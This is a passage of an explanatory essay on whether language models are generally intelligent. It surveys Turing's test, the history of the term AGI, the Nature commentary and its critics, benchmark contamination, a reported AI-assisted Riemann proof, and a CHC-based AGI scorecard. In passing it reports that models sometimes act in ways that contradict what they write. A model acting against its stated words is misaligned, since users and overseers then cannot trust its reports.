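# Are Language Models Generally Intelligent? How Definitions of Intelligence and AGI Lead to Opposite Answers

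## What "intelligence" and "AGI" have meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence. Researchers disagree about what that takes, and therefore about whether anyone has built one. George Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes two of them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because the range of things a user could ask of them was open-ended. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, holds that it has not arrived. He says a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet; it would read far less than a person does and learn much better. The two could agree on how much the models do and how much they read, and still disagree about which of these determines whether they are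 AGI.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, billions of them in the larger models. At the start of training those numbers are random and the predictions are worthless. A training program feeds the network a passage, the network gives a probability to each word that might come next, and the program compares those probabilities with the word that does come next. It then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. After a great many repetitions, over a large share of the text on the internet, the network predicts well enough to write: it picks a likely word, adds it to the passage and predicts again. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.)

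Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding its own answers to questions and problems when people or automatic checks rate them highly. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, works through problems in writing before answering, and uses tools such as a search engine. Many current models also take in images and sound.

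Agüera y Arcas thinks the first stage already explains the generality. Predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so he calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language and reasoning are separate enough that someone who loses the power of speech through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, as Musser notes. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation in the models.

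### Turing's substitute for a definition

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, tried to do without a definition. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with another. He wrote that if "machine" and "think" were defined by their ordinary use, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

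He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This gives the version that people now call the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

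Messages are typed so that looks and voices don't affect the result, and the questions can come from almost any field. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764, which the witness gets wrong after a thirty-second pause. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

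Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it loses the imitation game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does succeed. Losing the game is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think. Some philosophers also deny that success shows a great deal. In his Chinese Room argument, John Searle imagined someone who gives good answers in Chinese by following rules for handling its symbols, without understanding the language.

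None of this amounts to a theory of intelligence, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He noted that after the title, Turing uses "intelligence" only once, about the person who designs the machine, and "intelligent" only once, in a remark that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the strict discipline of computation. Easwaran also warned against treating Turing's mathematics as a claim about general intelligence. Turing had shown that computation is general in a precise sense: one digital computer, with enough storage and a suitable program, can imitate any other. But a universal machine may run another machine's program far more slowly than the original, so if intelligence includes responding in good time, the imitation could be much less intelligent.

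Turing thought the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also expected usage to change so much by the end of the twentieth century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. Usage has changed, but people who say that machines think can still expect to be contradicted. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in March 2025 that large language models pass the Turing test, yet the argument about whether the models are intelligent went on much as before. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites their paper when discussing how hard it is to distinguish machine text from human writing.

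### Where the term AGI came from

Research on such machines took the name "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went back to the founding proposal and found that researchers adopted the phrase quickly and without a formal definition. Over the following decades, many of them worked on one task at a time, with successes such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that "AGI" caught on among people who felt their colleagues had lost sight of the original aim, a machine with broad, humanlike abilities. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of other AI researchers.

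The earliest known use of the term comes from outside that quarrel. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that roughly match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind at almost any stage of industrial or military work. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He cared about whether such systems could replace people, and added that they need not be "conscious" or have any other ability that their job does not require.

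The researchers who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too provocative and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he wanted to avoid "strong AI", the phrase that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using, because it implied that existing programs such as Deep Blue were weak and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Somebody told him about Gubrud's earlier use a few years later.

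Goertzel acknowledged flaws in the term "AGI". He noted that no real system is completely general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. He also said of "intelligence" that, outside some very abstract mathematics, nobody has "a totally clear idea what it means". But he liked the term's echo of the "g factor", the general ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

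The book contains several definitions. In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) loosely describe AGI as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel go further and want a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A few pages later, without mentioning feelings, they list five abilities that a roughly humanlike system should have: solving problems without restriction to one domain, solving some kinds especially efficiently, combining general and specialised skills, learning from the environment and from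 teachers, and getting better at new kinds of problem with experience. They allow that this list may be too closely based on humans, whose own intelligence, they say, "is not all that general".

So Gubrud's AGI could be an unconscious replacement for workers, while the 2007 book's AGI had to understand and control itself. A language model that did every office job on request but never started anything on its own would fit Gubrud's definition well and could fail the book's.

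Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI, later searched the early literature to check a claim that people in 2010 would have recognised today's models as AGI. His search was brief and relied partly on memory, but he found no definition from that period that was both generally accepted and concrete enough to test. Some authors, including Goertzel and Pennachin, said the term had no agreed meaning. Others described general problem-solving in terms too vague to check, and Sotala's example is the wording about self-understanding and self-control. Still others cited a mathematical formula for intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, or Nils Nilsson's 2005 proposal that machines should be able to do most of the jobs people do for pay. Sotala remembered Nilsson's proposal as the nearest thing to a common definition that evidence could refute, and language models had not met it when he wrote.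 The person he was answering remembered the term differently, as meaning generality, as in something that could play chess, talk about chess, get bored with chess and change the subject.

The surviving texts support Sotala on the main point. They also show that there was no single original definition, so it is hard to accuse either side today of abandoning one.

The meaning of "AGI" kept changing afterwards. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had expected machines that could read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with physical objects, researchers narrowed AGI to mental tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness. He treats how capable a system is and how general it is as separate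 scales, on which a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict.

For a long time these differences had little practical effect. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that if machines had advanced smoothly from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's and then a person's, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead their abilities are jagged, meaning that they do some tasks very well and others, which people find no harder, very badly. A model can therefore meet one definition years before it meets another. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in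 September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Requirements and evidence

People who argue about whether a model is intelligent often do not make clear whether they are stating a constitutive requirement or offering evidence. A constitutive requirement is something a system must have to count as intelligent, whatever else it can do. Evidence makes it more or less likely that a system is intelligent, but is not part of the definition.

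In another comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares judging intelligence to judging whether fruit in a grocery store is real. Real fruit grew on a plant, and its appearance is only evidence of that, though shoppers can usually tell with a quick look. If they learn that people have put great effort into making imitation fruit and that the store may sell some, a quick look is no longer enough, even though what makes fruit real has not changed. Maudlin thinks fluent answers are similarly good evidence that an unaided human being is intelligent, but much weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine that a large team of engineers built to produce them.

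IQ tests show how this can happen. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a student project, a program of about 960 lines, that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few standard types of question, such as number series with a gap to fill, and guessed at the rest. A person's score is informative because people who do well on such questions tend to have other abilities too, which the program lacked.

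Turing had already made a version of the obvious reply. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners ask questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and that people politely assume that everyone thinks. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, in the *Nature* commentary that prompted the Daily Nous post, likewise say that nobody looks inside other people's heads before crediting them with intelligence. Maudlin agrees that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but he thinks its weight should depend on what we know about its source, and he denies that intelligence consists in behaviour alone.

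Other evidence can outweigh a failure that only suggests a lack of intelligence, but not a failure to meet a requirement for it. Suppose a model adds two numbers incorrectly. For a critic who thinks intelligence requires reliable addition, the model's success at law or chemistry is irrelevant. Another critic may think the error suggests shallow learning, and should then consider how the model does in law and chemistry before deciding.

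### Five kinds of definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart surveyed definitions of AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence* and concluded that the definitions rest on incompatible values and assumptions. Most definitions used in arguments about language models fall into five kinds, though some authors combine two or more.

- Broad competence: a system is generally intelligent if it performs well enough across a wide range of mental tasks, even if it is weak at some of them.
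- A full ability profile: a system must reach a human standard in every core mental ability, such as memory, reasoning and perception, so that one serious gap is enough to disqualify it.
- Learning ability: intelligence is how well a system masters things that nobody has prepared it for, and a large stock of existing skills does not count by itself.
- Work done: AGI is a system that can do most of the work for which employers now pay people.
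- Inner process: a system is intelligent only if it produces its behaviour in the right sort of way, so the same answers could come from an intelligent system or from one with no intelligence at all.

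## The case that broad competence is enough

The simplest reason to call a language model generally intelligent is the range of things it can do. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, a language model will attempt almost any task a user can put into words, and it does many such tasks well. On this view, "general" means broad, and a few weaknesses don't disqualify a model, just as they don't disqualify a person.

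### Generality before reliability

In 2023 the leading models, including ChatGPT and Claude, still invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, admitted these faults but argued that they did not affect whether the models were generally intelligent. They compared the models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and short of memory by later standards, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, so it could take on kinds of problem that earlier calculating machines could not. People still call it the first general-purpose electronic computer, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect the models of 2023 to be remembered as the first examples of AGI.

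They list five ways in which those models were general. The training text covers any topic that people have written about online. The models perform tasks ranging from summarising and translating to customer support. Many take in images as well as text, and some take in sound or signals from a robot. The models converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two languages even when the training data contain no translations between them. Users can also teach them new tasks by giving instructions.

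This last ability, which researchers call in-context learning, matters most to the argument. The model picks up a task from the prompt, without further training, using a few worked examples or only a description. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the made-up word "equiantonyms" as an example, defined as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model that has never seen the word can read the definition and answer with "give" and "take". Engineers building a narrow system must decide beforehand what it will do, and they spend much of their effort collecting labelled examples of that task. In-context learning extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe.

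Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a narrower claim than their title suggests. It covers information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and that have measurable results, so it excludes tasks like cooking a meal. They describe general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes-or-no property, but they see a real break between systems that do a fixed set of tasks and systems that take instructions.

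The ENIAC comparison supports that break less well than it seems to. A computer is general in the exact sense Turing defined, but nobody has proved anything similar about in-context learning. A model may learn one task from a prompt and fail to learn another that looks no harder, so we can only find out how general it is by testing it on many tasks.

### The argument in *Nature*

By early 2026, there were many more tasks to test the models on. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

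1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of mental abilities. Clear cases show what is sufficient: a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.
3. A fair test demands no more of a machine than of an individual person.
4. People infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, and the same kind of behaviour is evidence of intelligence in a machine.
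5. Current language models show at least as much breadth and depth as people accept as evidence of general intelligence in one another.
6. So current language models are, very probably, generally intelligent.

The rest of the argument depends on the definition in the second premise. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a passage from the commentary in which breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains, not "merely superficial engagement". The definition sets no exact threshold.

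Some philosophers reject the first premise. In his comment at Daily Nous, Easwaran noted that the commentary sets aside the view that general intelligence does not exist even in people. He thinks humans are clearly more general than thermostats, but that some animals, corporations and neural networks have a range so different from the human one that neither is "more general". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the commentary's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

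Chen can fall back on a conditional claim, which even someone who thinks that nobody has general intelligence can accept. He told Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California San Diego, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." Easwaran's point about different ranges is harder to reconcile with this claim, because a person's breadth and a model's breadth may not lie on one scale.

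### Which human?

The commentary starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system, one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". "A human" here could mean an expert, so that a model would have to do number theory as well as a number theorist. It could mean a composite of all experts, with their combined knowledge of number theory, medicine, law and every other field. Or it could mean one individual with an ordinary mixture of strengths and gaps.

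No person could pass a test that required the combined abilities of all humans. The post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues that people set this standard by accident when they ask for the abilities of "any human", which includes every genius, and then say that machines are far from "human level".

Chen and colleagues choose the individual, and Johnson lists four things that, on their account, general intelligence does not require:

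- Perfection, since even specialists make mistakes in their own subjects.
- Universality, since no individual can do every mental task.
- Similarity to humans, since the human brain is only one possible design for a mind.
- Superintelligence, since the question is whether machines match people and not whether they surpass them.

They treat the models' inventions of false information under the first of these, pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. Critics at Daily Nous answered that the errors differ in kind. One observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions lie outside their expertise, whereas it is hard to predict where a model will go wrong. This unreliability would be a reason to give a model a lower mark for depth, but it would rule out general intelligence only if general intelligence required knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

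A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, thought the individual standard too generous. The commenter argued that a model has vast stores of data, memory and energy, and that a person with the same resources would surely do at least as well. They suggested comparing a machine with a human who uses no more energy and space, and likened the usual comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection is fair if intelligence includes using resources efficiently. Chen and colleagues define intelligence by what a system can do, which makes the resources it uses a separate matter.

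The individual standard has another difficulty. People differ in whether they can do olympiad mathematics, but nearly all of them share many everyday abilities. A model could therefore outperform most people in every university subject and still lack an ability that almost everyone has. The argument is incomplete without a way to tell which of these shared abilities matter.

### Three tiers of evidence

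Johnson describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, which Chen and colleagues use instead of a single decisive test. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In Jones and Bergen's experiment of March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues said that the models had reached the first two tiers. They did not think the third was necessary for general intelligence, because very few people reach it.

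At that time the mathematical evidence was still modest. Models had solved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but a commenter at Leiter Reports quoted a new paper that warned against overstating these results. Four earlier AI solutions had turned out to repeat results already in the literature. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered another of the problems, apparently without its authors noticing. According to the new paper, the right expert could easily have dealt with any of the questions it covered.

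On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero and has deep consequences for the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it the next day and found all the steps valid. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the announcement whether AI would need several more years to prove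 the hypothesis. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

If a revolutionary breakthrough means settling a question that the best mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years, a language model has now helped to produce one, and the superhuman tier is no longer empty. But people usually expect a breakthrough to also give them new ideas, and so far this one has not. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge himself called it unreadable. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof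 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof.

The result is extra support for the argument in *Nature*, which did not need the top tier. It adds much depth in one domain but no breadth. Mathematics is also an unusual domain, because a program can check whether a proof is correct. According to one commenter at Leiter Reports, developers now train models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers and reward the reasoning that leads to correct ones. No program can check legal decisions in this way. Leiter argues that models decide cases like law students rather than judges, because they learn from published opinions, which often leave out the judges' political or policy reasons. Another commenter replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because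 a clever person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake. But the example does show why success in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where the deciding considerations are seldom written down.

### From behaviour to intelligence

The three tiers describe only behaviour, so the argument also needs the premise that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a machine. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, begins his criticism by separating what it would be for AI to have intelligence from how anyone could tell that it does. Chen and colleagues can accept that distinction and say that intelligence is breadth and depth of ability, and that people detect it through conversation and problem-solving.

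In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) doubts that people and machines are comparable here. He argues that nobody has an alternative explanation for human cognitive behaviour, but that text prediction, the mechanism engineers built into language models, is enough to explain what the models do. He would accept evidence of AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain.

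This standard seems too strong. No machine that we fully understood could meet it, and people would fail it too if neuroscience were ever complete. Vannacci also overstates how much the known mechanism explains. We know from it how training shaped a model, but not how the model arrives at a particular correct answer. Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

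Salvaggio raises the more practical worry that engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, which makes it circular to use such text as the test of thought. He says we should conclude only that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law. This worry is reasonable for conversation, where a reply can sound right and still be wrong. It is much weaker for mathematics and programming. Salvaggio partly concedes this, noting that code either runs or does not, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger case of the same kind, because a proof checker would have rejected a proof that only looked plausible.

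Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer demands about how a system works inside by separating two criticisms. The prescriptive criticism is that a system must be built a certain way to count as AGI, and the empirical one is that systems not built that way will fail. Success refutes the empirical criticism. In reply to the prescriptive one, they think a test should be enough to settle whether a system counts, and that if it isn't, people should improve the test. Critics who use the example of a giant lookup table deny that any improvement would be enough.

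### Bodies and human standards

The philosopher Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the commentary. In a comment at Daily Nous, he pointed out that it first describes AGI by reference to what humans can do, but then dismisses the objection that language models have no bodies as "an anthropocentric bias". The commentary says that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated with us by radio. Story replied that they might, but the alien would not have AGI as the commentary describes it, because it would lack the human ability to control movement.

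Chen and colleagues can avoid the contradiction by using humans to set how much ability is enough, without requiring the same abilities. Nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Similarly, a machine might lack some human skills and make up for them with others. This standard is closer to their second definition, which is based on breadth and depth, than to the informal one they start from, and Story's objection is strongest against that informal one.

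But if a defender may call any missing ability a human peculiarity, no failure can count against a model. One possible test is to treat an ability as inessential if people who lack it still clearly have general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and the commentary says that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. In the same discussion, David Duffy compared models' faults to neurological deficits such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and he does not think such deficits deprive a person of general intelligence.

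This test works for one deficit at a time. It doesn't show that a system could have all of them together and still be generally intelligent, and a model's critics usually have several in mind. Will Conner, another commenter, also doubted that Hawking was a fair example, since Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative throughout his adult life. Conner thinks the serious argument for embodiment is that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which has nothing to do with human bodies. That requirement does not obviously exclude a program that runs code, reads the error message and tries again.

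### Whose goals?

Conner's main objection concerned agency. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues had granted that language models do not form independent goals as people do, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. But they argued that intelligence does not require autonomy. They said the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks, would still be intelligent. Conner told Daily Nous readers that he would have pressed a student for much more argument than this. The Oracle example assumes that a system without goals of its own can be intelligent, which is what he questions.

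A commenter at Leiter Reports supplied the reasoning behind the objection. We call a response intelligent only in relation to a goal it serves. A calculator's goals come entirely from its user, and so, in a sense, does its intelligence. General intelligence means coping with new, open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task. This requires a system to work out for itself what is worth doing, and a system that waits for instructions leaves that to the user. The commenter added that the Oracle is no counterexample, because people believed a god with purposes spoke through it.

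The weak step in the argument is the move from open-ended situations to goals of one's own. A model told to make a small business profitable, and left to decide what that involves, must form many goals that nobody specified, even though the original aim came from a person. Employees are often in the same position. A reply at Leiter Reports notes that models trained to reason in writing already set themselves subgoals, keep track of them and return to them when another approach fails. It adds that models probably lack more independent goals because companies choose to make their products predictable, not because of a fixed limit.

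The remaining requirement is that a system's ultimate aims be its own. This may well matter for whether the system is a person or is responsible for what it does. It is less clear why it should matter for general intelligence, if the system can take up almost any aim and pursue it well in circumstances its makers did not foresee. Conner has shown that the Oracle example does not settle the question, but he offered his requirement as a plausible idea and did not argue for it at length.

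### Benchmarks and the charge of redefinition

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus challenge the evidence itself in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it tests particular skills under controlled conditions. They argue that success even on many benchmarks does not show that a system can cope with a changing world. Companies also have strong reasons to train models on the benchmarks or on similar material. Some chatbots passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. In medical studies that they cite, models still answered accurately after researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests that the models were not relying on it. Yet their performance became unstable after small changes to the test.

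Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded part of this three years earlier. When a person passes a law exam, they wrote, we assume that person has a wide range of related skills, but a model's training may closely fit the exam. They concluded that researchers should write better tests, with new concepts and questions that a model cannot answer from memory alone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the problem is more basic, because the same answer can come from very different processes. Their best example is an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of the same news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models often gave a confident verdict even when the material explicitly said that the matter was uncertain.

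This is a weakness, and a benchmark that recorded only the final ratings would miss it. Because it is a difference in behaviour, someone who judges intelligence by competence can count it against the models without looking inside them, by testing how well their confidence matches the evidence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that claims of AGI depend on changing what the term means. They say it originally meant flexible competence across many environments, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years until others replaced it with benchmark scores or the ability to do paid work. But Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI already described a system that could replace people at work, so the economic meaning is at least as old as the one they defend. Others accuse the sceptics of changing the standard once machines meet it. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) gives the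 example of chess, which critics called mere brute-force calculation after machines had mastered it. "Flexible competence across many environments" is close to the breadth and depth that Chen and colleagues ask for, so the two sides disagree less about the definition than about whether the models meet it.

Some of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote on that question in February 2026 is already out of date. They attributed the AI proofs of Erdős problems mainly to the rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure, but obscurity cannot explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say how new its techniques are, but if recombining old ones was enough, then recombination is far more powerful than they implied. They also said that models struggle with long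 chains of reasoning, a claim that is hard to maintain about a system that helped to produce 17 million lines of valid proof. Finally, they said that models depend extensively on people to evaluate and correct their work, but in mathematics a proof checker can now do much of that.

The economic studies they cite on which workplace tasks AI can do date from 2023, too early to show what the models of 2026 can do. Their other economic sources, both from 2025, are an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years and a report that only a minority of firms saw economically meaningful returns from it. Those figures concern what businesses gain from AI, which depends on how they use it as well as on what the models can do.

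The proof leaves other criticisms unanswered. Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof does not show that models have lasting goals of their own. A mathematical proof also does not test whether a model becomes less confident when the evidence is poor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey from October, still describes models that pass psychological tests designed for people but fail after small changes, or whose actions contradict what they write.

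## The case for requiring every core human ability

Defenders of broad competence allow a model's strong abilities to make up for its weak ones, but other researchers think general intelligence requires certain abilities. Someone who knows law, chemistry and a dozen languages but can't remember what happened this morning needs a lot of help to get through the day. For these researchers, a machine with the same memory problem is not yet generally intelligent, however well it does at other things.

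This view needs a list of the abilities that count, and its defenders borrow one from psychology. Psychologists drew up the list to describe people, long before language models existed, so they didn't design it to make machines pass or fail.

### Where the list comes from

The g factor, which Goertzel liked the term AGI for echoing, goes back to 1904. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores go together even on tests that seem to have little in common, and suggested that a single hidden quantity, g, lay behind them all. Factor analysis is the statistical method for inferring such hidden quantities. In its simplest form, each test score is a sum:

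score = constant + loading × hidden ability + noise

Researchers give many tests to many people, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and look for a small number of hidden abilities that would produce roughly those correlations. A test's loading on an ability measures how strongly the test depends on that ability. If researchers put all the scores on a common scale, the correlation between two tests of the same ability should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

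One hidden ability is not enough to explain the differences in people's test scores. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the largest single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that tests correlate more closely when they use the same material, such as words or shapes, or the same mental operation, such as memorising. These closer correlations suggest narrower abilities beneath g, but for decades psychologists could not agree on how to classify them.

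In 1993 John Carroll published a synthesis of hundreds of data sets on human cognitive abilities. He put general intelligence, or g, at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had a similar scheme, which separated fluid intelligence (solving new problems) from crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned), but they rejected a single g. *Giftedness*, a review of research on gifted people, recounts that Kevin McGrew combined the two schemes in 1997. Most major IQ tests now follow the combined version, called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) calls the way such tests were interpreted earlier a "duct-taped mash-up" of scattered findings, old theories and clinical lore.

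Psychologists still argue about whether g is a real capacity in the brain or only a convenient summary of the correlations. People who test machines can leave that question open because they use the broad abilities, not g.

### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) turned CHC into a test for machines. McGrew co-wrote it, as did Gary Marcus, who also co-wrote Quattrociocchi and colleagues' criticism of AGI claims. Hendrycks and colleagues count a machine as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, so a system with all 100 points is an AGI. They leave out touch and movement because they aim to test the mind, not the body.

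| Domain | Examples of what a tester asks for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | The warranty period given in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | A travel plan that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
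| Working memory | A list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | The name of a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Many uses for a pencil; facts without inventions | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Which of several shapes is a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | As many circles as possible, drawn with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
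| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system sorts cards by an unstated rule, which it has to infer from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

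Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and let anyone grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good result on a public dataset as necessary but not sufficient, since a company may have trained its model on the same or very similar questions. To catch this, they advise testers to reword questions. The drawback of this flexibility is that two careful graders may reach different totals.

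Most of the tasks are easy for people, and the scale stops at what an educated adult can do. Arithmetic is worth two points and calculus another two. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately limit the scale this way because they want to know which ordinary abilities a model lacks, and it can lack them even if its performance in one domain is extraordinary.

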